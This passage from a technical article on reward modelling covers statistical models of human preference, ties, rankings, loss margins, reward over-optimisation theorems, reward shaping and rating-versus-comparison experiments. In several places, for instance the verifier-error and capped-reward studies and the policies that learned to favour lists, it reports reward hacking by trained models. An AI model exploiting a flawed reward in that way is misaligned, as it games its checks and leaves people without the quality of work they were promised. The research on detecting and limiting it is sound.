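The two models make similar predictions. With $s = 10$, Thurstone's model predicts that people prefer C to B 64% of the time and D to B 98%. With $h = 10$, Bradley–Terry predicts 62% and 95%.

The "noise" in these formulas can come from differences between annotators rather than carelessness. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives both models by assuming that each annotator has a fixed bias for or against each answer, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. Biases that follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, lead to Bradley–Terry, and normally distributed biases lead to Thurstone. On this reading, a 60% preference means that 60% of people prefer the output, and asking the same person twice adds no information. An even split may mean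 that two outputs are nearly identical in quality, or that they are very different and divide their readers.

Comparisons don't measure absolute quality. If every notice improved by 20 points, every probability above would stay the same, so the developer has to choose an arbitrary zero point. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) does this by making the qualities sum to zero. When judges compare only answers to the same request, each request has its own arbitrary zero, and the developer can't tell whether the best notice is better than the best poem. A reward model fitted to comparisons has the same problem. One trained in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and none of them marked the point where an answer becomes good.

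The manager can recover the absolute level of quality by including an anchor, which is a notice of known quality. Suppose the anchor is barely fit to post and has a quality of 50. Beating it shows that a notice is acceptable. But under Thurstone's model, D beats this anchor 99.8% of the time and the notice with a quality of 100 beats it 99.98% of the time, so comparisons with it hardly separate the two. To measure excellence, a developer needs an anchor that is itself excellent.

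### Ties and forced choices

Neither model allows a judge to call two outputs equal. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added ties in 1967 by requiring the perceived gap to exceed a threshold $\eta$ before the judge names a winner. With $\Delta = (q_i - q_j)/h$,

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(\Delta - \eta), \qquad P(j \succ i) = \sigma(-\Delta - \eta)$$

and ties take the remaining probability. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two outputs' strengths, where an output's strength is $e^{q/h}$. In terms of the gap $\Delta$, with $\nu$ setting how common ties are, this gives

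$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2} + \nu}$$

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains how the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models differ. In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the two strengths, as in Bradley–Terry. In Rao–Kupper, it also depends on the tie threshold. The tie rate also falls more slowly under Davidson as the gap in strength grows. If equal notices tie 24% of the time, notices 20 points apart tie 17% of the time under Davidson and 11% under Rao–Kupper.

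Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both formulas to votes from Chatbot Arena and got errors above 10% on ties. When they let the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots, the errors fell by a factor of about 100. Some pairs evidently tie more often than their scores would predict, so a tie is only a rough sign that two outputs are equally good.

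Many developers forbid ties so that annotators have to choose. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge each pair using six options, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no option for equally good. The preferences averaged about zero for 22% of the pairs, and the researchers left those pairs out of training. Forcing a choice between nearly equal answers does no harm if many people judge the pair, because their votes average near 50%. If only one person judges it, a choice that is close to a coin toss enters the training data as a preference.

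Annotators who rate two answers equally may still prefer one when forced to choose. Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers annotators had scored as equally helpful. Some of that agreement must be chance, because three people choosing at random would all pick the same answer a quarter of the time. The researchers also averaged the three most similar votes out of as many as five, which makes chance agreement even more likely.

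### Rankings and best–worst choices

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best output, then the best of the rest, and continues until none is left:

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e^{q_k/h}}{\sum_{l=k}^{n} e^{q_l/h}}$$

With $h = 10$, the manager puts D first 88% of the time, then C ahead of B and A 62% of the time, then B ahead of A 98% of the time, so the whole order is correct 54% of the time. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's treatment of ties to larger sets like this one.

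The Plackett–Luce model assumes that an extra option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. That assumption often fails among the best outputs, where a generator may produce several near-copies of its best answer. A near-copy of D would take first places mostly from D, but Plackett–Luce predicts that it takes them from D and C in proportion to their existing shares. Long rankings also tire people. Shah and colleagues cite advice to show at most seven options, and they expect choices to get noisier as the number grows.

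In a best–worst choice, the judge names only the best and the worst of a set. With four outputs, the best beats the other three and the worst loses to the remaining two, so two picks settle five of the six pairs. For the notices, the manager would pick D and A, leaving only the order of B and C open. If the set contains an obvious failure, the "worst" pick only identifies something a complaint would have revealed. Developers who want to learn about strong outputs should therefore fill the set with them.

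### Circular preferences

All of these models give each output a single number, so they can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose the notice has three excellent versions, one brief, one warm and one detailed. One resident ranks them brief, warm, detailed; the second warm, detailed, brief; the third detailed, brief, warm. Each resident is consistent, but two of the three prefer brief to warm, two prefer warm to detailed, and two prefer detailed to brief. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this paradox, which Condorcet described, to show that no reward model can capture every group preference.

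Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry model learns in such cases. Training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the data, giving more weight to pairs that judges compare more often, so the choice of pairs can affect which output ranks first. If the residents compare all three pairs equally often, the three notices get equal scores and the model predicts 50% for every pair instead of 67%. If they never compare the brief notice with the detailed one, the model ranks the brief notice first and predicts that it beats the detailed one 80% of the time, although only a third of the residents prefer it.

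More data doesn't fix a model whose assumptions are wrong. When Pukdee and colleagues trained on 131,072 simulated comparisons, predicted preferences were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points if the true preferences followed Bradley–Terry and 6.6 if they did not. They also warn that Bradley–Terry may fit badly when the preferred answer is an edited version of the rejected one. Such editing is an obvious way to collect data on excellence, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that for some requests Meta's annotators improved the better of two answers and ranked the edited version first.

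### Ratings against comparisons

Suppose a developer can buy $N$ judgements to estimate the difference between two outputs of similar quality. With ratings, each output gets $N/2$ of them. The average for each output has a variance of $2s^2/N$, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of

$$\frac{2s^2}{N} + \frac{2s^2}{N} = \frac{4s^2}{N}$$

With comparisons, the developer observes the share $\hat{p}$ of wins and inverts Thurstone's formula. Near an even split, $\hat{p}$ has a variance of $1/(4N)$. The normal curve has a height of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ at its centre, so a small error in $\hat{p}$ becomes an error in quality $\sqrt{2}\,s \times \sqrt{2\pi}$ times as large. The variance of the estimated difference is therefore

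$$\frac{1}{4N} \times 2s^2 \times 2\pi = \frac{\pi s^2}{N} \approx \frac{3.14\,s^2}{N}$$

For the same number of judgements, comparisons are more precise than ratings, but each comparison requires reading two outputs. If $M$ is the number of outputs read, the variance is $4s^2/M$ for ratings and $6.28\,s^2/M$ for comparisons. Comparisons are less precise per output read because the judge perceives how large the difference is but reports only its sign.

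Comparisons can make up for this in two ways. People may be less noisy when they look at two outputs side by side, or comparisons may cancel differences in leniency that would add noise to ratings. If a different person gives each rating and leniency varies between people with variance $\ell^2$, the variance for ratings becomes $4(s^2 + \ell^2)/M$. Comparisons are then more precise once $\ell$ exceeds about $0.76s$, or 7.6 points on the notice scale. This advantage disappears if the same people rate both outputs, because their leniency then also cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other.

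The format matters more when there are more outputs. The next table applies the same reasoning to four outputs of nearly equal quality. It assumes normal noise of the same size in every format and no differences in leniency. The calculation favors the saturated ratings by treating the scale below the top score as infinitely fine-grained.

| Feedback on four near-equal outputs | Variance of an estimated difference, in units of $s^2/M$ |
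|---|---|
| Ratings, none at the ceiling | 8.0 |
| Ratings, 70% of them top scores | 12.2 |
| Ratings, 90% of them top scores | 22.3 |
| Ratings, 99% of them top scores | 110 |
| Ranking of all four | 10.5 |
| Best and worst of four | 11.3 |
| Separate pairs | 18.8 |

Ratings make the most efficient use of reading time when the scale has no ceiling. Once 90% of ratings are top scores, every other format in the table is more efficient, and at 99%, ratings require about ten times as much reading as rankings or best–worst choices. Separate pairs are inefficient because the judge has to reread each output for every new comparison. Best–worst choices are nearly as efficient as full rankings, and the judge makes only two picks. The advantage of rankings and best–worst choices is probably somewhat smaller in practice, since people judge less consistently when they compare four outputs at once.

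Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, proved a more general result. They considered $d$ items and $n$ judgements, spread evenly over the items or over all pairs. Rating noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, comparison noise one of $\sigma_o$, and no quality lies further than $B$ from the average. They measured the minimax risk: the squared error of the best possible estimation method in the case that is worst for it. For ratings, the risk per item is exactly $d\sigma_c^2/n$. For comparisons under Thurstone's model,

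$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{risk per item} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right)$$

The risk grows with $d/n$ in both formats, so more items or a bigger budget favors neither. The choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities. Comparisons are certain to be better when $5\sigma_o^2/\kappa^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and ratings when $0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2 > \sigma_c^2$.

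These bounds are too far apart to settle most real cases. Since $\kappa$ is never more than a quarter, ratings must be at least nine times as noisy as comparisons before the theorem guarantees that comparisons have lower risk. For many outputs of similar quality, the risk of comparisons is about $0.79\,d\sigma_o^2/n$ by the calculation behind the table. Comparisons then have lower risk for the same number of judgements if their noise is less than about 1.13 times that of ratings, and for the same number of outputs read if it is less than 0.8 times. Shah and colleagues advise developers to try both formats on a few items with known answers and measure the noise. In their crowd experiments, comparisons usually produced fewer errors.

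### How many comparisons a small difference takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference $p$ at the usual 5% level, a developer needs

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

comparisons. The gaps in this table are on the notice scale, using Bradley–Terry with $h = 10$.

| True preference | Gap in quality | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
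| 55% | 2 points | 780 |
| 60% | 4 points | 190 |
| 75% | 11 points | 29 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect it. For the 55% preference, ratings with no ceiling and the same noise would take about 990 judgements, which is more than pairwise comparisons would take. But a rating requires reading one output rather than two, so ratings would take about 990 readings instead of 1,560.

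Developers can collect that many comparisons when they evaluate models. Sun and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, more than 26,000 per model. In training data, each answer is typically compared with only one other answer, once. A single vote can't establish a 55% or even a 75% preference between two answers. A reward model can still learn from such votes because it pools them across answers with similar features. It may learn that people like practical advice in notices even if the votes can't establish for certain that D is better than C.

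### Choosing which outputs to compare

Under Bradley–Terry, the information that one comparison gives about the gap between two outputs is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first output wins. This is the same formula as for complaints, and it is highest when the outputs are equally good. Comparing B with C therefore gives about 250 times as much information as comparing D with A, because the result of the second comparison is nearly certain in advance.

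Complaints become less informative as outputs improve, and a developer can do little about it. With comparisons, the developer can keep $p$ near a half at any level of quality by matching strong outputs with strong ones. Adaptive pairing does this in rounds. Judges first compare some random pairs, and the developer fits provisional scores. Judges then compare outputs whose scores are close or uncertain, and the developer updates the scores and repeats this step. Swiss-system chess tournaments work similarly.

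For reward models, the simplest version is uncertainty sampling, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as choosing the pairs on which the reward model is least confident. But a reward model can be unsure because it knows too little or because the two answers really are equal, and in the second case another vote is wasted. A more careful method looks at the features of the answers as well. If the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi$, a comparison adds

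$$p(1-p)\,(\phi_1 - \phi_2)(\phi_1 - \phi_2)^{\top}$$

to the information about the weights. Two identical answers have $p = 0.5$, but their features don't differ, so comparing them adds nothing. The most useful pairs have similar scores for different reasons, such as a warm notice and a detailed one. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, chose pairs by this kind of criterion, applied to the last layer of a reward model. They conclude that good data combines moderate differences in reward with broad coverage of the kinds of answers.

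If judges compare each output only with the next one in the order, errors add up along the chain. Shah and colleagues showed in 2015 that, with $d$ outputs and $n$ comparisons, the total squared error of a chain grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$, compared with $d^2/n$ when judges compare all pairs equally often. For 100 outputs, the difference is roughly a hundredfold, ignoring constants. Comparing every output with one common anchor also achieves the better rate, provided the outputs don't differ too widely in quality. Pukdee and colleagues found in simulations that training mostly on very weak or very strong opponents also left the scores poorly connected and less accurate.

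Close pairs are the most informative but also the hardest to rank correctly, and some developers drop them. Meta filtered out samples with similar responses before it trained the Llama 3 reward model. This filtering removes many nearly random labels, but also some of the evidence about what separates one strong answer from another.

### Preference strength in the loss

Having judges say whether the preferred output is "slightly" or "much" better recovers some of the information lost when a comparison records only which output they preferred. Under Thurstone's model, a plain choice between two outputs of similar quality keeps 64% of the information in the perceived difference. Adding the two labels gives four possible answers and keeps up to 88%, if judges use the labels at well-placed cut points. The variance per output read then falls from $6.28\,s^2/M$ to about $4.5\,s^2/M$, close to the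 $4\,s^2/M$ of unsaturated ratings. However, judges may differ in how large a difference they call "much", which brings back a kind of leniency.

The ordinary training loss for a reward model doesn't use the strength. If $\Delta$ is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. Developers have changed it in two main ways:

$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

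The margin loss and the scaled loss both use a larger $m$ for stronger preferences. The margin comes from *Llama 2* (2023), and Afsharrad and colleagues list its values as 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four labels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, with $m$ at 3, 2 and 1. They point out that scaling the loss amounts to repeating pairs in the training data when the preference is stronger.

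The two losses push the scores apart with different strengths, as this table shows for a pair labelled "much better" with $m = 3$.

| Current gap $\Delta$ | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The scaled loss pushes the two scores apart hardest when they are equal, and this push then fades at the same rate as the ordinary loss's. The margin loss keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap between them is well above 3.

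These losses can also favour different answers. Suppose six people find D slightly better than a rival notice, and four find the rival much better. The ordinary loss favours D by six votes to four. The scaled loss gives the six votes a weight of 1 and the four a weight of 3, so the rival wins by 12 to 6. If 1 and 3 are used as margins instead of weights, D stays ahead by about the same gap as under the ordinary loss. Whether the scaled loss is right depends on whether the developer wants a minority's strong preferences to be able to outweigh a majority's weak ones.

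The values of $m$ are guesses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scaled loss with weights of 1, 3 and 10, so a strong preference counts ten times as much as a slight one. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such numbers are not based on any model of how people choose the labels. They instead apply the ordered logit to the gap between two scores, so that "slightly better" covers one range of perceived gaps and "much better" covers the range above it. They fit the cut points to the data during training. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that the Rao–Kupper model of ties is an ordered logit with one cut point on each side of zero. Reward models trained with the best version of Afsharrad and colleagues' method came first in 7 of 12 test settings, so the hand-set values often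 did as well or better.

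## How much errors among the best outputs cost: mathematical argument

A reward model fitted to ratings or comparisons will rank some outputs in the wrong order. Training pushes the policy towards the outputs it scores highest, so a mistake about the best outputs may do more harm than the same mistake about the worst. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a formula for the difference.

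### The theorem

Each of the starting model's outputs has a percentile in true quality, $r^*$, from 0 to 1. The proxy reward ranks the same outputs differently, and a function $f$ maps each output's true percentile to its proxy percentile. A perfect proxy would have $f(r^*) = r^*$. Training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{f(r^*)/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means more training pressure.

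The first result is that the KL divergence from the starting model doesn't depend on $f$. Reordering the outputs changes which output gets which score, but the scores themselves stay evenly spread from 0 to 1, and the divergence depends only on that spread. (For $\beta$ of 0.1 or less, it is very close to $\ln(1/\beta) - 1$.) Two proxies with the same $\beta$ therefore move the policy equally far, and their win rates over the starting model can be compared directly:

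$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

Here $u$ is a position in the proxy's ranking, and $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true percentile of the output in that position. The weight $w(u)$ measures how strongly training favours the position. Its denominator makes the weights add up to one, so the win rate is an average of true quality, weighted heavily towards the top of the proxy's ranking. At $\beta = 0.1$, the top position has 148 times the weight of the middle one, and 63% of the trained policy's outputs come from the proxy's top tenth. That share rises to 99% at $\beta = 0.02$.

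This table applies the formula to a perfect proxy and three faulty ones.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Perfect proxy | Reverses the best 10% | Reverses all but the best 10% | Puts the worst 1% on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.493 | 0.768 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.642 | 0.815 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.842 | 0.779 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.974 | 0.597 |
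| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.368 |

When the proxy reverses the order of the best 10% of outputs, the win rate peaks at about 0.925, near $\beta = 0.037$, then falls towards 0.900 as $\beta$ decreases further. Under extreme optimisation pressure, the policy produces only the output with the highest proxy score, which is actually the worst of the best 10%. The average proxy score keeps rising even as the win rate falls, so this simple error reproduces the pattern of over-optimisation. A proxy that instead reverses the order of the worst 10% lowers the win rate by only about one millionth at $\beta = 0.1$.

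Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking the best outputs accurately is enough to guide training. Models they trained on rubrics refined with strong answers resisted over-optimisation for longer. But accuracy at the top is enough only under strong optimisation pressure. At $\beta = 0.1$, a proxy that ranks the best tenth correctly and reverses the rest scores 0.642, far below the 0.890 of a proxy that reverses only the best tenth. The first proxy does better only above a KL divergence of about 2.4. Ranking the best 40% correctly is safer, reaching 0.893 at $\beta = 0.1$ even if the proxy reverses everything else.

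The last column of the table shows a different kind of error at the top. A proxy that gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of outputs eventually ruins the policy, whereas confusing excellent outputs with very good ones can lower the win rate by at most 0.1 here, because everything in the best tenth is good. Real collapses often look more like the first case. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), group-relative training raised the share of answers that a faulty checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. A developer who sees a collapse like that should first use failure reports to look for bad outputs with high scores. Better judgement between good and excellent outputs would fix the milder decline.

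### Do the assumptions hold?

Using percentiles is mostly harmless. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) makes a similar assumption about proxy scores and notes that a developer can rescale scores to fit it. However, percentiles don't show how large the differences between outputs are. If readers can barely tell the best tenth of notices apart, reversing their order does almost no harm, but it lowers the win rate in the formula as much as if the differences were large.

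A more serious assumption is that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so two notices of equal quality always get the same score, even if one is longer or more flattering. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) instead treats the reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious component. It gives a small example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward seemed predictive on the training data.

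Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, dropped this assumption for best-of-$n$ selection. They replace $f^{-1}(u)$ with $Q(u)$, the average true quality of all outputs at position $u$ in the proxy's ranking:

$$\text{quality of the selected output} = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The weights again favour the top. With 64 samples, the selected output comes from the proxy's top 1% nearly half the time. The average quality of selected outputs can fall as $n$ grows only if $Q$ turns down somewhere, which random errors don't always cause. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large for good and bad outputs, more samples keep helping. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning occasionally enormous, the highest score eventually becomes uninformative and the selected output is no better than average. If errors are larger for bad outputs, even normal errors can make selection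 worse than choosing at random.

Khalaf and colleagues state that, as pressure grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. This seems too strong for a proxy that is wrong in several places. The theorem in *Whether or Where?* only implies that quality reverses at most as many times as $Q$ does, so quality could fall and then recover.

The same study tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with up to 32 answers per request. In six of them, answers scoring in the top eighth were correct less often than average, and all six involved the same programming benchmark. Overall ranking accuracy was almost as good as accuracy at the top for predicting where limiting the number of samples would help. That weakens the practical case for measuring the top separately. But these tasks have right and wrong answers, so the study didn't test whether reward models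 can tell good answers from excellent ones.

The theorem also does not cover ties. *Discretizing Reward Models* tested reward models on requests with several equally good answers. One model, GRM, gave such answers roughly equal scores only 41% of the time. The rest of the time, its scores differed in ways unrelated to quality, which training could exploit. Merging scores that were probably equal raised this figure to 79%, but the share of better answers that clearly outscored worse ones fell from 97% to 83%.

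Finally, the theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum. In practice, a policy learns most from outputs it already writes often. In the simplest model of training, each output's internal score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. In the earlier example, the starting model writes B and C (both rated 4) 30% of the time each and D (rated 5) 10%, and the average rating is 3.2. The first update therefore raises the scores of B and C in proportion to $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ each, but raises D's in proportion to only $0.1 \times 1.8 = 0.18$. The excellent notice at first becomes less likely relative to the mediocre ones, although the reward ranks all four correctly.

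*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start of training. Giving the mediocre output a reward below its true value can remove the delay. The paper also shows that, over a fixed length of training, reward errors on sufficiently rare outputs have almost no effect. Errors in scoring excellent outputs may therefore matter little until the policy begins to produce them.

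Shang and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier for the starting model, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, whereas a reward for satisfying both could teach it both. This is a reason to widen the reward gap between acceptable and excellent outputs.

### The case for flattening the top

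Other researchers recommend the opposite, a reward that rises steeply up to "good enough" and then levels off. A proxy is often least reliable among the highest scores, where it had few training examples, and improving an already good answer may be worth little.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a reward from a definition. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, and they want the policy to write answers in proportion to their starting probability times their probability of being good. If $r$ comes from a Bradley–Terry model, the reward that achieves this with $\beta = 1$ is

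$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

This log-sigmoid reward rises as fast as $r$ when $r$ is far below the reference, half as fast at the reference, and hardly at all far above it.

Wang and colleagues give the example of two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw reward with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by only 1.01. They argue that if the reference is already good, people would find little difference between the two answers, and a reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

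The second point is stronger than the first. The gap is as large as the one between complaint rates of 1% and 0.1%, so people who saw both answers should again prefer the better one 91% of the time. If the scores are accurate, the log-sigmoid reward discards a difference that most readers would notice. The argument for flattening therefore holds only if the scores are wrong or the difference is visible but unimportant.

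In the notices example, flattening the reward makes training less effective at raising the share of D, the best notice. Dividing the notices' qualities by 10 gives Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 6, 6.5 and 9. With C as the reference and $\beta = 1$, training on the raw reward raises D from 10% of outputs to 72%. Training on the log-sigmoid reward raises D to only 26%, and C remains the most common notice at 42%. Because the log-sigmoid reward still ranks D first, the developer can compensate by lowering $\beta$ to 0.2, which brings D to 85%. A hard cap at C's score would give C and D the same reward, so C would stay three times as common as D at any $\beta$.

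Wang and colleagues set the reference for helpfulness at the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off too early, and if it is too high, the transformation has no effect. Policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw one at every KL divergence. They also relied less on writing lists and telling people to consult a professional, two tricks that the reward model scored highly. But one of the two measures of helpfulness counted any answer above the 85th percentile as a win, so it couldn't show whether flattening the reward had reduced quality above that level.

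Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid itself, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, as the reward. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the predicted probability that the answer beats the reference. They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with different rewards and compared it with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests with an automated judge. These are the win rates after one pass through the data, adjusted for length:

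| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

These results compare the models at the end of training, after some had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid did little for the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly helped by keeping the policy near its peak for longer, so the developer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. They attribute much of this benefit to the critic, a second model that PPO uses to predict rewards and that extreme scores can destabilise. The benefit was smaller with group-relative training, which has no critic.

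Group-relative training can also undo the flattening. Suppose three good answers score 3, 4 and 5 above the reference. The log-sigmoid shrinks the range of their rewards from 2 to 0.04. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then widens it, giving advantages of −1.36, +0.36 and +1.01, compared with −1.22, 0 and +1.22 for the raw scores. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the general problem that a bounded extra reward can still dominate the advantages. Flattening has no effect on best-of-$n$ selection with a single reward, because a log-sigmoid or sigmoid leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

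Capping the reward also doesn't correct a proxy that rewards the wrong thing. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a capped reward for relieving simulated needs. In both tasks, they relieved the needs without solving the task, although solving it was the optimal strategy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining bounded rewards with limits on how far the policy moves, because reshaping the reward isn't enough on its own under very strong optimisation.

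### When flattening is better than ranking

In the theorem's setting, suppose a developer gives every output in the proxy's top tenth the same reward. Under extreme optimization pressure, the policy produces only those outputs, in their original proportions. If they really are the best tenth, its win rate is 0.95, at a KL divergence of 2.30. This would be the ceiling for failure-only feedback if the judge objected to everything below the 90th percentile. At the same divergence, a perfect ranking gives a win rate of 0.963, and a ranking that reverses the order within the top tenth gives 0.925.

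Now suppose the proxy ranks the top tenth correctly for some requests and exactly backwards for the others. At this divergence, ranking is better than flattening only if the order is right for at least 65% of requests, so guessing the order would be worse than ignoring it. The required accuracy falls towards 50% as pressure increases, because an accurate ranking allows further gains while the flattened policy stays at 0.95.

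Flattening helps more when terrible outputs get the highest scores. For the proxy that puts the worst 1% on top, giving equal rewards to its top tenth yields a win rate of 0.86, compared with a peak of 0.815 from training on its ranking. But one output in ten is still terrible, and no choice of $\beta$ will eliminate these outputs. The developer would have to find out what is wrong with them and correct the proxy.

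A single cap is also a crude way to flatten rewards. *Discretizing Reward Models* compared clipping extreme rewards with merging scores that were probably equal, which leaves larger differences in place. The researchers deliberately trained a reward model partly on a preference for words like "possibly". When that preference made up 10% of the data, clipping worked well. At 20%, clipping made the policy much worse at its main task, while merging limited the hedging and preserved performance. With ordinary reward models, merging improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and caused no clear losses in the rest. The researchers warn that merging may slow learning and lower the best performance a model can reach.

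Gains beyond "good enough" are worth less in some uses than in others. For the manager, calls to the office fell more between C and D than between B and C, so the step from acceptable to excellent mattered most. A developer deciding where the reward should level off has to check some of the highest-scoring outputs against a more trustworthy judgement and see whether quality still rises with the score.

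## Experiments in which people rate and compare the same items

The theory doesn't specify how noisy people are when they rate and when they compare. To measure this, researchers have people judge the same items in different formats. If the items have known answers, researchers can count the errors. If not, they check whether people agree with one another, or give the same answers on a later day.

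### Seven tasks with scores and comparisons

Shah and colleagues, whose 2014 theorem gave the conditions under which comparisons beat ratings, also ran seven experiments with 100 participants each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned each participant either to give every item a number or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the higher value. To count errors the same way for both groups, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons. If someone put one circle at 30% of its box and the next at 40%, that counted as picking the second circle. A tie counted as half an error.

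| Task | Error, scores converted | Error, direct comparisons | Median time, scoring | Median time, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a box that a circle fills | 18% | 6% | 181 s | 98 s |
| Distance between two cities | 46% | 17% | 305 s | 84 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 31% | 20% | 134 s | 66 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 17% | 13% | 70 s | 31 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 46% | 40% | 525 s | 144 s |
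| Relevance of image search results | 27% | 22% | 185 s | 105 s |
| Product taglines | 31% | 29% | 342 s | 251 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means the share of answers on which participants disagreed.

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in every task than scores converted into comparisons, and they took less time, even though a pair of scores contains more information than a comparison. If people compared two items by privately scoring each one, the converted scores would be just as accurate, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare this way. For example, someone may know that New York is closer to Boston than Chicago is without knowing how many miles Chicago is from Boston.

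The advantage was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging generated text. With about 50 people in each format, a difference of two percentage points is weak evidence.

Fewer errors per judgement also don't guarantee better estimates, since a comparison doesn't show how large a difference is. Shah and colleagues therefore repeatedly drew five people from each format, fitted the standard statistical model to their answers and compared the resulting estimates with the true values, which was possible for three of the tasks. Comparisons gave a much lower squared error for distances (0.168, against 0.330 for scores) and a somewhat lower one for pitch (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling, where the error rates had been similar, scores had a very slightly lower squared error (0.350 against 0.358).

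Comparisons recovered the order of the items better than scores did in all three tasks. For distances, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one, was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with scores. Even for spelling, it was 0.277 with comparisons and 0.129 with scores. A developer who only needs to pick the best of several outputs cares more about this order than about the exact gaps between items.

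### Best–worst choices and rating scales

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best–worst choices with a nine-point scale. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Each method received about 64,000 annotations, each either one rating or one best–worst choice among four terms.

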